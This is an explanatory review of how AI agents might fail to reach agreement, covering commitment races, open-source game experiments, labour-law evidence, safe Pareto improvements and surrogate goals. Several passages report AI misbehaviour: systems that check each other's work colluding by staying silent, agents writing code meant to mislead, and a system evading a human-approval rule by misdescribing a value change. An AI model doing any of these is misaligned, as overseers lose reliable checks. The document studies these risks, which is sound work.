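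Even an agent that only wants to defend itself can end up in conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies severely but define bullying by different standards of fair division. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could get.

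These standards often agree, but not always. Suppose the systems are dividing 100 hours of computing time, and the first can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives each system 50 hours. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of the most it could use, so the first gets 33 and the second gets 67. If each has committed to the standard that favours it, perhaps years before they met, their demands add up to 117 hours, and each judges that the other is demanding more than its fair share.

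Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo gives reasons why AI systems might differ. An AI system could make a devastating commitment simply by editing its code, others could verify that commitment more easily, and a victim might find it harder to retaliate. Concern for reputation might also restrain AI systems less than it restrains people. Nobody has measured how large the difference would be, and Kokotajlo says he isn't certain that the problem is big.

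### DiGiovanni's model of bargaining between AI agents

In the simplest form of the race, agents can only lock in fixed demands. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) lets them commit to programs, and at different times. It divides an encounter at time T, when each agent first knows which single program the other has committed to.

After T, the programs bargain. Each reports its demand and what it will do if they don't agree, such as walking away or starting a conflict. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, a program demands everything if it can prove that the other would eventually give in. Otherwise, it accepts no less than half and fights if they disagree.

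Before T, an agent can prepare by narrowing down its future program step by step, for instance by handing its remaining decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular theory of rational choice. It can also spend time thinking or developing better ways to commit, and it can open or close the channels through which it would learn of the other agent's commitments. Either agent may close a channel to show its opponent that an early commitment to a high demand can't influence it.

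DiGiovanni assumes that the agents make only fully credible commitments and have no private information. He doesn't claim that this is realistic, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that decentralised cryptographic systems can enforce agents' commitments but introduce new security risks. He makes these assumptions to rule out the most familiar causes of breakdown and see whether any others remain. One that remains is each agent's uncertainty, before T, about what the other will choose to commit to. No audit can remove this uncertainty, because the other agent may not have chosen yet.

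### Three ways to avoid incompatible demands

If both agents can see that a clash would hurt them, they should look for a way to rule it out. DiGiovanni considers three ways and argues that none is guaranteed to work.

The union's agent could read the firm's program, on a server that both sides trust, and then commit to a compatible demand. But an agent that reads first is probably willing to adapt, so the firm's program may contain a clause that demands more from any agent that has read it. If the clause demands 70 out of 100, the union's agent gets 30 by reading. If it commits to 60 without reading, it gets 60 when the firm's program yields and nothing when it doesn't. It does better not to read if it thinks the firm's program is more likely than not to yield. The firm's agent can reason the same way, and then both commit without reading the other's program.

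The union's agent could instead commit without looking, but to a program that adapts. Such a program might demand 60, check whether the two demands are incompatible, and drop to 40 if they are. When two of these programs meet, both drop and they can split the money equally. But against a program known to drop to 40, the firm's agent does better with one that never drops, since it then gets 60 instead of 50. If both agents reason this way, both submit programs that never drop. (Renegotiation programs, which the next section describes, avoid this weakness by conceding nothing to an opponent that raises its demand to exploit them.)

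The agents might also reason so similarly that each can treat its own choice as settling the other's. An agent that expects its opponent to do whatever it does will see that if it insists on 60, both will, so it will ask for 50. DiGiovanni objects that, besides sharing a theory of rational choice, the two agents would need to picture the situation the same way, notice the same evidence and take the same shortcuts in their calculations.

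The resemblance needn't be certain, though. Suppose an agent believes its opponent is either an exact twin, which will choose as it does, or a pushover that will accept any demand. If the agent insists on 60, it gets 60 from a pushover and nothing from a twin. If it asks for 50, it gets 50 from either. It therefore does better to ask for 50 than to insist on 60 if the chance of a twin is above about 17%. For 50 to be better than a demand for 90, the chance would have to be above about 44%. Copies of one model could avoid many clashes this way if they can recognise each other and if they count their own choices as evidence about their twins' choices. Some theories of rational choice reject using one's own choice as evidence in this way, because neither copy's choice causes the other's.

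### Would rational agents learn to predict each other?

In standard game theory, much of this would be a temporary problem, because the predicted outcome is an equilibrium, which requires each side to be right about what the other will do. DiGiovanni drops this assumption, and a small example shows how much it matters.

Suppose two agents are dividing 100, and each secretly binds itself either to insist on 60 or to accept as little as 40. They split the 100 equally if both accommodate and get nothing if both insist. Insisting pays only if the other agent insists less than 20% of the time. In the symmetric equilibrium, each insists exactly 20% of the time, and 4% of negotiations fail. But modest errors in the agents' beliefs can change that rate greatly. If each believes the other insists only 10% of the time, both insist and every negotiation fails. If each believes the figure is 30%, both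 accommodate and none fails.

Defenders of equilibrium reply that rational agents wouldn't keep making such errors. They can study each other's past behaviour, and economists have proved that under some conditions, players who keep learning from a repeated game end up close to an equilibrium. DiGiovanni answers that past behaviour may not predict what an agent will do now. Its earlier negotiations may have had lower stakes or been protected by courts, and it may have revised its views of others since. In this setting an agent also has a reason to avoid learning about its opponent's demand, because the knowledge may lead it to settle for less.

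A second defence is that a rational agent can predict what another would do by asking what it would do itself. This assumes there is only one rational way to bargain. DiGiovanni thinks it more likely that there are several groups of rational agents, and that only members of the same group can predict each other well by introspection.

Defenders also say that equilibrium describes real behaviour well. DiGiovanni disagrees, and Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment on commitment supports him. But the experiment doesn't support pessimism, because participants demanded less than the equilibrium required and soon lost almost nothing to breakdown.

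DiGiovanni's argument convincingly shows that full credibility and full information don't guarantee agreement. It gives little indication of how often agents would fail to agree, since that depends on beliefs the model leaves unspecified. It applies least to routine business. Two purchasing agents that have each taken part in a million similar negotiations have plenty of relevant data, and neither gains much by refusing to look at it. The argument is strongest for a rare, very high-stakes negotiation between systems that different developers trained separately. In his 2023 essay, DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole, and objects only to arguments that treat this as certain.

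### Can a better decision theory avoid the race?

Some critics think that only badly designed agents would race to commit first. In their view, an agent should respond to early commitments in a way that makes them pointless. If it instead makes the best of whatever its opponent has committed to, it makes committing early profitable.

Suppose an agent regards an equal split of 100 as fair and meets an opponent that has committed to demanding 60. The agent accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The opponent then averages slightly less than 60 × 5/6 = 50, so it would have done better to ask for 50. If the opponent demands 80, the agent accepts with a probability slightly below 5/8, and the opponent again averages slightly less than 50. The opponent gains nothing by demanding more than half, however early it can commit.

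This works if the opponent foresees the rule when it commits. An opponent that has already locked in 60 without foreseeing it can't back down, and one such negotiation in six fails. The rule also assumes that both sides agree on what is fair. If each considers 60 its own fair share, it thinks the other deserves only 40 and accepts a demand for 60 at most two thirds of the time. At least a third of negotiations then fail, though neither side meant to bully the other. If each claimed 52 instead, about 8% would fail. The rule makes greed unprofitable and keeps losses small when the two sides' standards are close, but some negotiations still break down.

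Other critics hope that updatelessness will help. An updateless agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its opponent. It won't make a concession that this policy rules out just because it learns of an early commitment, so opponents have less reason to hurry to commit. But Kokotajlo observes that becoming updateless amounts to making a large number of commitments at once, which agents might also rush to do. DiGiovanni accepts that updatelessness protects agents from commitments that overlook some obvious contingency. But each agent still has a reason to keep its demand independent of the other's, and if both do so, their demands may be incompatible. In a game of chicken, for example, the drivers crash if each acts as though the other will have to swerve.

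### Experiments with readable strategies

For a long time, programs were bad at analyzing each other. In 2013, an open tournament gave each entrant's program access to its opponent's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the analysis went so badly that the top three places went to programs that ignored the code and played at random.

Language models read code much better. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, collected 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs had uninformative names and no comments, and 84% of the time when meaningless strings replaced every name in the code. Programs that used randomness were harder to classify. These models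 are old, and newer ones would probably do better. But predicting how a program treats a harmless opponent is easier than predicting how it would respond to one's own demand.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents built on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. There were ten runs of ten rounds each. Before each new round, an agent could read its opponent's previous program, see the results and rewrite its own. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their score. Others also had to avoid deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group could deceive when it helped. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the disk-space example, and a game in which two players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's.

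All three kinds of agent generally earned most against honest agents, but exploited them only moderately. Agents allowed to deceive wrote more programs designed to exploit an opponent's weakness, and they were almost the only ones to write code meant to mislead a reader, but they didn't earn much more than their opponents. In a simulation where successful types became more common, the purely score-maximising agents took over in the coin game, while in the prisoner's dilemma a population could settle on either honest or deceptive agents.

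The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In later rounds, the agents mostly wrote new programs in response to what had happened, and a judge model classified only 9.9% of later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one. A program is a weak commitment if the agent can replace it after every round. So the experiment shows that language models can read and write conditional strategies, but not what they would do if they couldn't change a strategy once they had chosen it.

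Duclaux and colleagues had eight hand-written programs play a prisoner's dilemma and varied how much they could learn about each other. The programs included the cautious and trusting ones described above. Each side received 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual refusal. When the programs could read each other completely, the equilibria fell into three groups. Both sides always cooperated in the first, cooperated 61% of the time and averaged 1.5 each in the second, and always refused in the third. In simulations where more successful programs became more common, every population ended in full cooperation.

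With partial transparency, each program received only a signal about which of the eight it faced. Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the share of uncertainty the signal removed, from 0 to 1. They also set a caution level, which was how sure a program had to be that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. At a caution level of 0.8 and transparency of 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual refusal. When transparency was 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. At a caution level of 0.5, transparency of 0.14 was enough if the signal described the opponent's behaviour, and 0.07 if it described the text of its code. Programs that required certainty cooperated only under full transparency.

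Duclaux and colleagues also call this cooperation collusion. They are thinking of developers who have AI systems check each other's work. If each system would gain by reporting the other, but both do better when neither reports, cooperating means staying silent, and the check fails. Bargaining agents could pose a similar problem if they used their insight into each other at the expense of outsiders, much as shops' price-matching promises can keep prices high for customers.

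Transparency helps only if it reveals what a program will do. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can change its program's behaviour without changing what the other side observes, the possible outcomes are the same as with no transparency. A firm that tests a union's agent with sample offers therefore learns little if the agent can tell a test from the real negotiation. The simulations cover only eight programs, all far simpler than language models, and some of the results depend on a convention for pairs whose outcome rests on an unsolved problem in logic.

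None of these experiments asked agents to divide something when they disagreed about the right division. Glass's tournament comes closest, because some of its strategies had conflicting rules for whom to punish. Nine strategies, each a short document in plain English, took turns as the dictator, who either split 60 equally with the other player or kept it all. The dictator's choice could depend on the other player's document. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and decided what the dictator's strategy required. Two other models judged the same pairings, and all three agreed on 76 of the 81.

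Strategies that shared only with certain kinds of player did better than those that always shared or always took. But two of the three most successful, Cooperation coalition and Chivalry, took from each other. Cooperation coalition punishes anyone who shares with exploiters, including players who always share. Chivalry treats each player as that player would treat someone who always shares, so it takes from Cooperation coalition, which takes from Chivalry in return. Each could read the other's rule perfectly, and punished the other because of that rule.

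The two enemies received as much money as two players who shared, since each enemy took 60 once and got nothing once. They were worse off only because Glass assumes that the second 30 is worth much less to a player than the first. On that scale, each enemy scored 4.1 over the two games, while each player who shared scored 6.9. A strike or a war would also destroy part of what the two sides were dividing.

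When Glass let successful strategies spread, the feud between Cooperation coalition and Chivalry ended because one side nearly died out. From 2,000 random starting populations, Cooperation coalition and its allies won 79.6% of the time, and Chivalry and its allies won the rest. Cooperation coalition earned more when the two started with equal shares of the population, so Chivalry generally needed a head start of at least ten percentage points to win. Agents that have permanently bound themselves to rival standards can't switch, so neither standard would disappear and the agents would keep punishing each other for as long as they kept meeting.

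## Ways to prevent breakdown or make it cheaper

Agents that have permanently bound themselves to incompatible demands can't repair the damage afterwards, so any remedy has to be in place before they bargain. Labour law also sets the rules of a negotiation in advance, and its record shows how well such rules work. Much of the best evidence comes from Canada, where each province writes most of its own labour law, so researchers can compare provinces with and without a rule, and the same province before and after it adopts one.

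### Conciliation, cooling-off periods and strike votes

Many provinces have required conciliation, in which a government official tries to bring the two sides together before a strike may begin. Some added a three-member board that publishes its recommendations. Many also imposed a cooling-off period of two to 21 days after conciliation, and several allowed a strike only if a majority of union members voted for it.

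*The Effect of Labour Relations Legislation on Strike Incidence* (Gunderson, Kervin and Reid, 1989) examined 3,347 agreements and found significantly fewer strikes where the law required strike votes or conciliation boards. It found no link between strikes and the length of cooling-off periods. *The Effect of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Strikes and Wages* (Cramton, Gunderson and Tracy, 1999) used 4,340 private-sector negotiations from 1967 to 1993, each covering at least 500 workers. The table gives its estimates and the cause of breakdown that each rule might address.

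| Rule | Change in the chance of a strike (percentage points) | Standard error | Cause it might address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conciliation by an official | −1.5 | 5.6 | Private information, mistakes |
| Conciliation by an official and a board | −3.7 | 5.3 | Private information, mistakes |
| Ten days of cooling off | −0.8 | 4.3 | Mistakes made in haste |
| Compulsory strike vote | −7.5 | 3.0 | Leaders who want a strike that members don't |
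| Right to reopen the contract early | −6.2 | 3.7 | Uncertainty about the years ahead |
| Ban on replacement workers | +12.2 | 8.7 | None (it strengthens the union) |

Only the estimate for strike votes is more than twice its standard error. Cramton and colleagues reproduced the 1989 findings, including the benefit of conciliation, when they used only contracts from 1971 to 1985. When they added earlier and later years, that benefit became much smaller and was no longer statistically significant. They suggest that unions and firms already bring in outside help when they expect it to work, so forcing them to do so adds little. Chun and colleagues point out that even where conciliation is associated with fewer strikes, it may work only by making strikes slower and more expensive to start.

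Cooling-off periods had no clear effect on strikes, as Cramton and Tracy's model predicts. In the model, both sides already take into account the strike that may follow a short wait. If the costs of a dispute change after 30 days, the later costs have 97% of the weight in setting the wage for a three-year contract. But the model can't explain why each ten days of cooling off was associated with 4.2% lower wages. Provinces may have made other changes at about the same time that affected wages.

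The evidence for strike votes is more consistent. *The Effects of Public Policy on Strike Duration* (Gunderson and Melino, 1990) studied 7,546 Canadian strikes and found that compulsory votes were the only policy that substantially shortened them. The size of the effect is surprising because many unions' own rules already require a vote. Cramton and colleagues infer that some leaders start strikes that most members don't support. Votes on finished contracts can have the opposite effect, as at Boeing, where members rejected a deal their leaders had recommended.

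A right to reopen the contract lets the two sides renegotiate some terms before it expires, so each negotiation fixes those terms for less time. In the signalling model, a firm proves that it is poor by losing a share of the contract period to a strike, so a shorter contract requires a shorter strike. Strikes were shorter where the law allowed reopening, and wages were about the same. But where a union could reopen the contract because of new technology, strikes were about five percentage points more common, although the theory predicted fewer.

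### Bans on replacement workers

Cramton and colleagues found that strikes were 12 percentage points more common under a ban on replacement workers, although supporters of such bans have argued that they would reduce strikes. Strikes under a ban also lasted about 24 days longer and were followed by wages 4.4% higher. The estimate for strike frequency is very imprecise, with a standard error consistent with anything from a five-point fall to a 29-point rise. The other two estimates are significant only at the 10% level in the summary by Cramton and Tracy. Only Quebec had a ban for most of the period. Ontario and British Columbia adopted theirs in January 1993, three months before the data end.

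Other estimates vary widely. Gunderson and colleagues found about twice as large an effect on the number of strikes, while Gunderson and Melino found that strikes lasted only seven days longer. John Budd, who studied manufacturing contracts up to 1985, found no significant effect on strikes or wages.

If the 1999 estimates are right, a ban costs the two sides an extra 1.9 million Canadian dollars per negotiation in lost work. The union still has a net gain of 2.9 million because of higher wages, while the firm loses 4.8 million. These figures leave out the picket-line violence that a ban may prevent.

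A ban makes a strike less dangerous for the union, which then has more reason to call one. Other measures that protect one side from losses during a strike seem to have a similar effect. Cramton and Tracy cite American studies in which strikes were more common when unions had more cash to pay strikers, and in states where unemployment benefits covered some of the workers left idle by a dispute.

These results may not describe today's labour market, because most of the studies use data that end in the early 1990s. *The Impact of Collective Bargaining Legislation on Strike Activity and Wage Settlements* notes that globalisation and outsourcing have since changed North American industry considerably.

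### Arbitration

A government can also prevent a strike by having an arbitrator impose the terms. This makes disagreement much less damaging, but it may make the two sides less willing to settle, which labour economists call the chilling effect. Suppose an arbitrator always splits the difference. If the union demands 70 out of 100 and the firm offers it 30, the union gets 50. If the union had come down to 60 during the talks, it would have got only 45. Both sides therefore do better to make no concessions and let the arbitrator decide.

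Final-offer arbitration is meant to prevent breakdown by making the arbitrator choose one of the two offers unchanged. Suppose the arbitrator thinks 50 is fair and picks the offer closer to it. If the firm has offered 45, a union that asks for 70 gets 45, while one that asks for 54 gets 54. Each side therefore has a reason to make a moderate offer, and once the offers are close, both have little to gain by not settling.

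The laboratory experiment in *The impact of compulsory arbitration on bargaining behavior* supports this reasoning. About 10% of negotiations failed without an arbitrator. A third failed when an arbitrator could impose any terms, but final-offer arbitration raised the failure rate only slightly. The share of pairs that split the money equally doubled under final-offer arbitration, to 80%.

Dickinson's *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution* tested a rule that combines the two usual kinds of arbitration. If the arbitrator's own idea of a fair settlement lies between the two offers, she picks one of the offers. Otherwise, she imposes her own idea. In theory this should bring the offers together, but it produced more disputes than either conventional or final-offer arbitration.

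New Jersey forbids police and firefighters to strike and sends their unresolved wage disputes to arbitration. In 1996 it switched its default from final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must pick one side's offer, to conventional arbitration, in which the arbitrator can choose any wage. In *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution*, Kong, Silveira and Tang used a model built from the earlier cases to simulate the later ones under the old rule. The gap between the two sides' offers was more than twice as wide under conventional arbitration, and the offers gave the arbitrator less than half as much information about the right wage.

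Even so, they found that conventional arbitration produced wages closer to what state law treats as ideal, because the arbitrator didn't have to accept either side's figure. The comparison covers only disputes that reached an arbitrator, so it doesn't show which system leads more parties to settle on their own.

Arbitration could also prevent breakdown between two AI agents that had each locked in a demand for 60 out of 100, if their commitments allowed arbitration. A final-offer arbitrator would give one of them 60 and the other 40. But the agents would first have to agree on an arbitrator, and agents with different standards of fairness would choose different arbitrators.

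### Honouring a simulated fight

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. It doesn't require the agents to agree on what is fair. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022 for people who delegate a negotiation without knowing how their delegates will handle it.

Let p be the programs that the agents would otherwise have used, and let f be a rule that turns them into new programs. The rule is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every p in some specified range, no agent gets less under f(p) than under p. If the original programs would have reached a good agreement, f can leave the result unchanged.

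The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent conflict between powerful AI systems, gives simulated conflict as an example. Suppose two agents each demand 60 out of 100. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the fight destroys 40. The winner takes the remaining 60 and the loser gets nothing, so each expects 30 on average.

Suppose both agents had committed beforehand to simulate any fight on a computer they trust and to honour the result. They make the same demands and still fail to agree, but the simulated fight destroys nothing, so the winner takes all 100 and each agent gets 50 on average. If one agent would win 70% of the time, a real fight would give them 42 and 18 on average, and a simulated one would give them 70 and 30, so both gain and the stronger agent keeps its advantage.

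Single combat between two champions, in place of a battle between their armies, is a historical precedent for settling a conflict by simulation. The difficulty was getting the losing army to go home. Agents that can make binding commitments could solve this problem, provided they also trust the simulation.

### Why cheaper conflict may raise demands

An agent that expects a clash to do little damage has less reason to avoid one. Suppose agent A believes there is a 90% chance that agent B's program will accept 40 out of 100, and a 65% chance that it will accept 30. If B's program refuses, the two agents fight with even odds, as before.

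| Kind of fight | A's demand | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 60 | 57 | 39 |
| Real | 70 | 56 | 30 |
| Simulated | 60 | 59 | 41 |
| Simulated | 70 | 63 | 37 |

A does best to demand 60 if the fight would be real and 70 if it would be simulated, because A loses less from a simulated fight if B refuses. B then expects 37 with simulation, compared with 39 with real fights. If B foresees this, it won't agree to simulate.

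B has a similar temptation. It might accept 40 to avoid a real fight in which it expects 30, but it would turn down 40 for a simulated fight in which it expects 50. Simulated conflict is therefore a safe improvement only if both agents keep bargaining as if the fight would be real.

A renegotiation program is one way to make breakdown less harmful. It contains the agent's original program and follows it if the other agent doesn't use a renegotiation program. If the other agent does use one, the program still makes its original demand. It proposes a less harmful outcome only if the two demands clash, and that outcome takes effect if the other program proposes the same one.

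In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AI systems negotiate over which values to give a successor. One demands 50% of the influence, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands and still fail to agree. Each then tries to take control by force, which is bad for both, but nobody triggers the device, so the outcome is much less bad than it would have been.

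### Keeping demands the same

The main safeguard, which the Center calls participation independence, is for an agent to demand the same amount whether or not its counterpart takes part in the improvement. If A demands 60 either way, B expects 41 by joining and 39 by staying out, so it joins. But B stays out if A demands 70 only from agents that join.

This safeguard doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose A expects most agents to join and therefore demands 70 from everyone. Its demand doesn't depend on whether B joins, so A satisfies participation independence. B expects 37 if it joins and 30 if it stays out, so it joins. But B would have been better off if nobody had invented simulated conflict.

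A stricter condition, foreknowledge independence, would rule this out. It requires A to demand what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that B wouldn't take part, which here is 60. Some researchers consider this condition important, but the Center on Long-Term Risk finds the argument for it less clear and still wants to establish whether it is necessary.

Another approach limits how much each agent can get from the less harmful outcome that replaces a fight. Suppose the only possible agreements are 60–40 and 40–60. If both agents demand 60, each might then accept only outcomes that give the other at most 40, which is what the other would have got by conceding. The best outcome both would accept gives them 40 each. This wastes 20, half as much as a real fight, but neither agent does better than if it had conceded.

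### When each agent would choose to take part

DiGiovanni and colleagues used a limit of this kind in a 2024 paper. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, they identified conditions under which every agent prefers to take part and none ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded. All of these conditions are open to question.

One condition is that the agents commit independently of each other. In practice, an agent may announce its commitment early to influence what the other does. The Center says its unpublished work suggests that the main argument holds without this condition, but it hasn't finished checking.

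The result also requires each agent to believe that counterparts that refuse to take part won't bargain harder against it just because it is willing to renegotiate. This seems reasonable if the agents can read each other's programs closely, because an agent that bargained harder would lose the fallback. But an agent might check only whether its counterpart uses these devices, and treat their use as a sign of weakness.

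Each agent must also be able to verify what the other's program would have done in situations that didn't arise. B can see that A is demanding 60, but it needs to know that A would have demanded 60 if B had stayed out. B could check this by reading A's program if it were short, but currently can't do so by reading the weights of a large neural network.

Agents may also disagree about which improvement to use. The stronger side might want a simulated war, while the weaker side wants a coin toss. This recreates the original bargaining problem, although the agents now disagree only about how to avoid a disaster. In the 2024 paper, each agent can offer a set of acceptable outcomes, so it is easier to find one that both accept. The Center reports a flaw in one of the paper's algorithms, which offers the fallback unconditionally and so gives the other side a reason to bargain harder. Making the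 offer conditional should fix this, but nobody has confirmed that formally.

Oesterheld himself raised the further objection that an improvement on the agents' usual strategies needn't be better than every other strategy they could adopt. Showing that simulated wars are better than real ones doesn't explain why an agent should choose them over a third approach.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a goal added to an agent to protect against threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob has an AI agent that decides how to respond. He gives it the added goal of preventing Alice from burning $100, and has it treat her burning the money as just as bad as the advertisements.

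Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. The threat costs her the same to carry out, and the agent is equally likely to give in. But if the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

Suppose the market is worth $300 to either Alice or Bob, the advertisements would cost Bob $400, and the agent gives in to half of all threats. Alice gains $300 if it gives in and loses $100 if it refuses, so either threat is worth $100 to her on average. Bob's expected loss falls from $350 to $150 because he no longer loses $400 when the agent refuses.

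If the two threats work equally well, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob can give her a reason by making his agent care slightly more about burned money than about the advertisements, so that she can spend a little less for the same chance of success. She must also believe that the agent has this goal. If Bob secretly told it to ignore threats to burn money, Alice would go back to the advertisements.

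Bob could instead commit his agent never to give in to any threat. That would also protect him if Alice knew about it, but it would take away her chance of getting the market, which a surrogate goal leaves unchanged. She would therefore have reason to resist his commitment or to make one of her own first.

Giving an agent a surrogate goal may also avoid the need to verify what a program would have done in other situations. Alice would only have to check that Bob had changed his agent's goals and handed the whole decision over to it. But the surrogate goal needs to be in place before the demands are set. An agent that already has the goal cares about the threats its demands might provoke, so it has no reason to inflate them. If Bob sets the demands first, knowing that threats will soon be harmless to him, he may ask for too much.

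### Putting surrogate goals into language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can treat a threat to burn money exactly like an ordinary threat. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. It threatens either to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant or to burn the same amount of its own money. Every scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 baking pineapple pizzas.

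They compared four methods:

- A prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained GPT-3.5 to respond to threats to burn money as it would to ordinary ones.
- A three-step procedure, run by a separate piece of code, asked the model whether the scenario contained a threat to burn money, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the rewritten version. Each step took place in a new conversation.
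- A variant of this procedure used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The researchers ran each scenario 20 times to estimate how often the model gave in. They then squared the difference between how often it gave in to the threat to burn money and how often it had originally given in to the ordinary threat. A squared difference of 0.001 corresponds to about three percentage points. Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, the three-step procedure was nearly as good, and the prompt did much worse. This order was the same for all the models tested.

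The prompt probably did worse because it gave the model too much information. A model that can tell it is facing a threat to burn money can also infer that refusing will hurt nobody, so it may be less likely to give in. In the three-step procedure, the model that responds is given only an ordinary threat, so if the first two steps work perfectly, its response must match the one it would give to an ordinary threat. Fine-tuning also avoids explaining surrogate goals, since its most successful version trained the model on its own responses to ordinary threats.

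A surrogate goal shouldn't affect anything else the agent does. Bob doesn't want his agent to campaign against an artist who burns banknotes, for example. To test this, the researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by roughly one to five percentage points, and fine-tuning changed them by about nine. The prompt changed them by a little over five points if the model reasoned before answering, and by more than ten if it didn't. The prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests, mostly because the model refused more questions.

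The three-step procedure therefore did best overall, although GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced results. The models are several generations old, and newer ones might follow the prompt better.

The experiment tested only the agent that receives the threat. No other agent had to decide which threat to make or whether to believe in the surrogate goal. The threatened agent could only give in or refuse. A real business could answer hostile advertisements with advertisements of its own, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

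Before the researchers adjusted the models' instructions, some models almost never gave in to threats, while others often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to serious ones. A surrogate goal copies how an agent already responds to threats, so it can't correct an agent that responds badly.

### Early commitments that rule these devices out

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that an early mistake could prevent this. For example, an AI system might lock a successor into demanding 60% with no provision for renegotiating after a clash. The successor couldn't add that provision later, even if both sides wanted it.

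A sensible safety rule could also prevent an AI system from adopting a surrogate goal. Suppose developers forbid their system to change its values without human approval, and a war between AI systems then kills everyone who could approve a change. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals that applies only when the system cannot consult a human. But a system might wrongly conclude that nobody is available, or describe some other change of values as a surrogate goal.

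The Center plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, and to ask AI companies to keep these devices available where that takes little effort. It acknowledges that its interventions could backfire, for example by making AI systems too slow to adopt commitments that would help. Its researchers have so far found current models mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given extensive background material. A company that asked such a model to design its negotiating agent could rule these devices out without realising it.

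## Forecasting breakdown between AI agents

Simulated fights and surrogate goals take effort to build. Whether they are worth that effort depends on how often AI agents will fail to agree and how much damage those failures will do.

If the parties to a dispute were given a forecast of its exact course, they would settle on the predicted terms at once, and the forecast would be wrong. This is called the Hicks paradox. A forecast of how often a certain kind of dispute breaks down avoids the problem because it doesn't identify which disputes will do so, just as an insurer can predict how many houses will burn without knowing which ones. Such forecasts usually start from a base rate, the share of similar past cases that ended in breakdown.

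### How often current agents miss a deal

*Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on a benchmark called TERMS-Bench. Each model haggled over a price in 1,800 episodes against a program with fixed rules and a limit that the model couldn't see. A deal was possible in 1,200 of the episodes because the buyer's limit was above the seller's. Twelve of the models missed between 0.1% and 4.9% of the possible deals, with an average of 1.5%. GPT-4o-mini, which is much older and smaller, missed 47.8%.

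Reaching a deal in this test is easy. A simple rule that gives up 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit with every offer also closed 99.9% of the possible deals, though it captured only 39% of the available gains, compared with 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. The counterpart's design also excludes the most worrying cause of breakdown, which is a negotiator binding itself to a demand. The counterpart's offers can only move towards its limit, and it walks away only from offers worse than that limit.

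Agents that bargain hard don't necessarily lose more deals. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), five leading models bargained with each other 15,000 times, each as both buyer and seller. Each agent knew only its own limit, and neither knew whether a deal was possible. The most successful model opened with extreme prices and then conceded enough to close, which gave it both the largest share of the gains and the highest agreement rate. A cautious model that conceded quickly did worst as a buyer on both measures. An extreme opening that leaves room for concessions lets an agent learn what the other side will accept, as the union does in the screening example.

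The effects of training may matter more for a forecast than today's rates do. When Bergemann and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on examples of negotiations, the models roughly doubled their share of the gains but reached fewer deals. Reinforcement learning against a fixed opponent then restored the deals but lowered the models' share. Similarly, in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026), statistical agents built for the game earned the most by making aggressive proposals that others frequently rejected, while language models were more conservative. Some of today's high agreement rates may therefore reflect caution that companies will train away if it costs them money.

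Agents have also traded real goods. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees each gave a Claude agent a budget of $100 and a list of belongings to sell. Without asking anyone's approval, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over $4,000 in total. These figures don't give a failure rate, because an unsold item may have had no willing buyer.

The experiment suggests that an agent's model is more useful for predicting failure than its instructions. In versions of the market that mixed two models, people represented by Claude Opus 4.5 completed about two more deals each than people represented by the smaller Haiku 4.5. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether an item sold. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a later experiment in which agents traded books, also found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than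 the instructions did.

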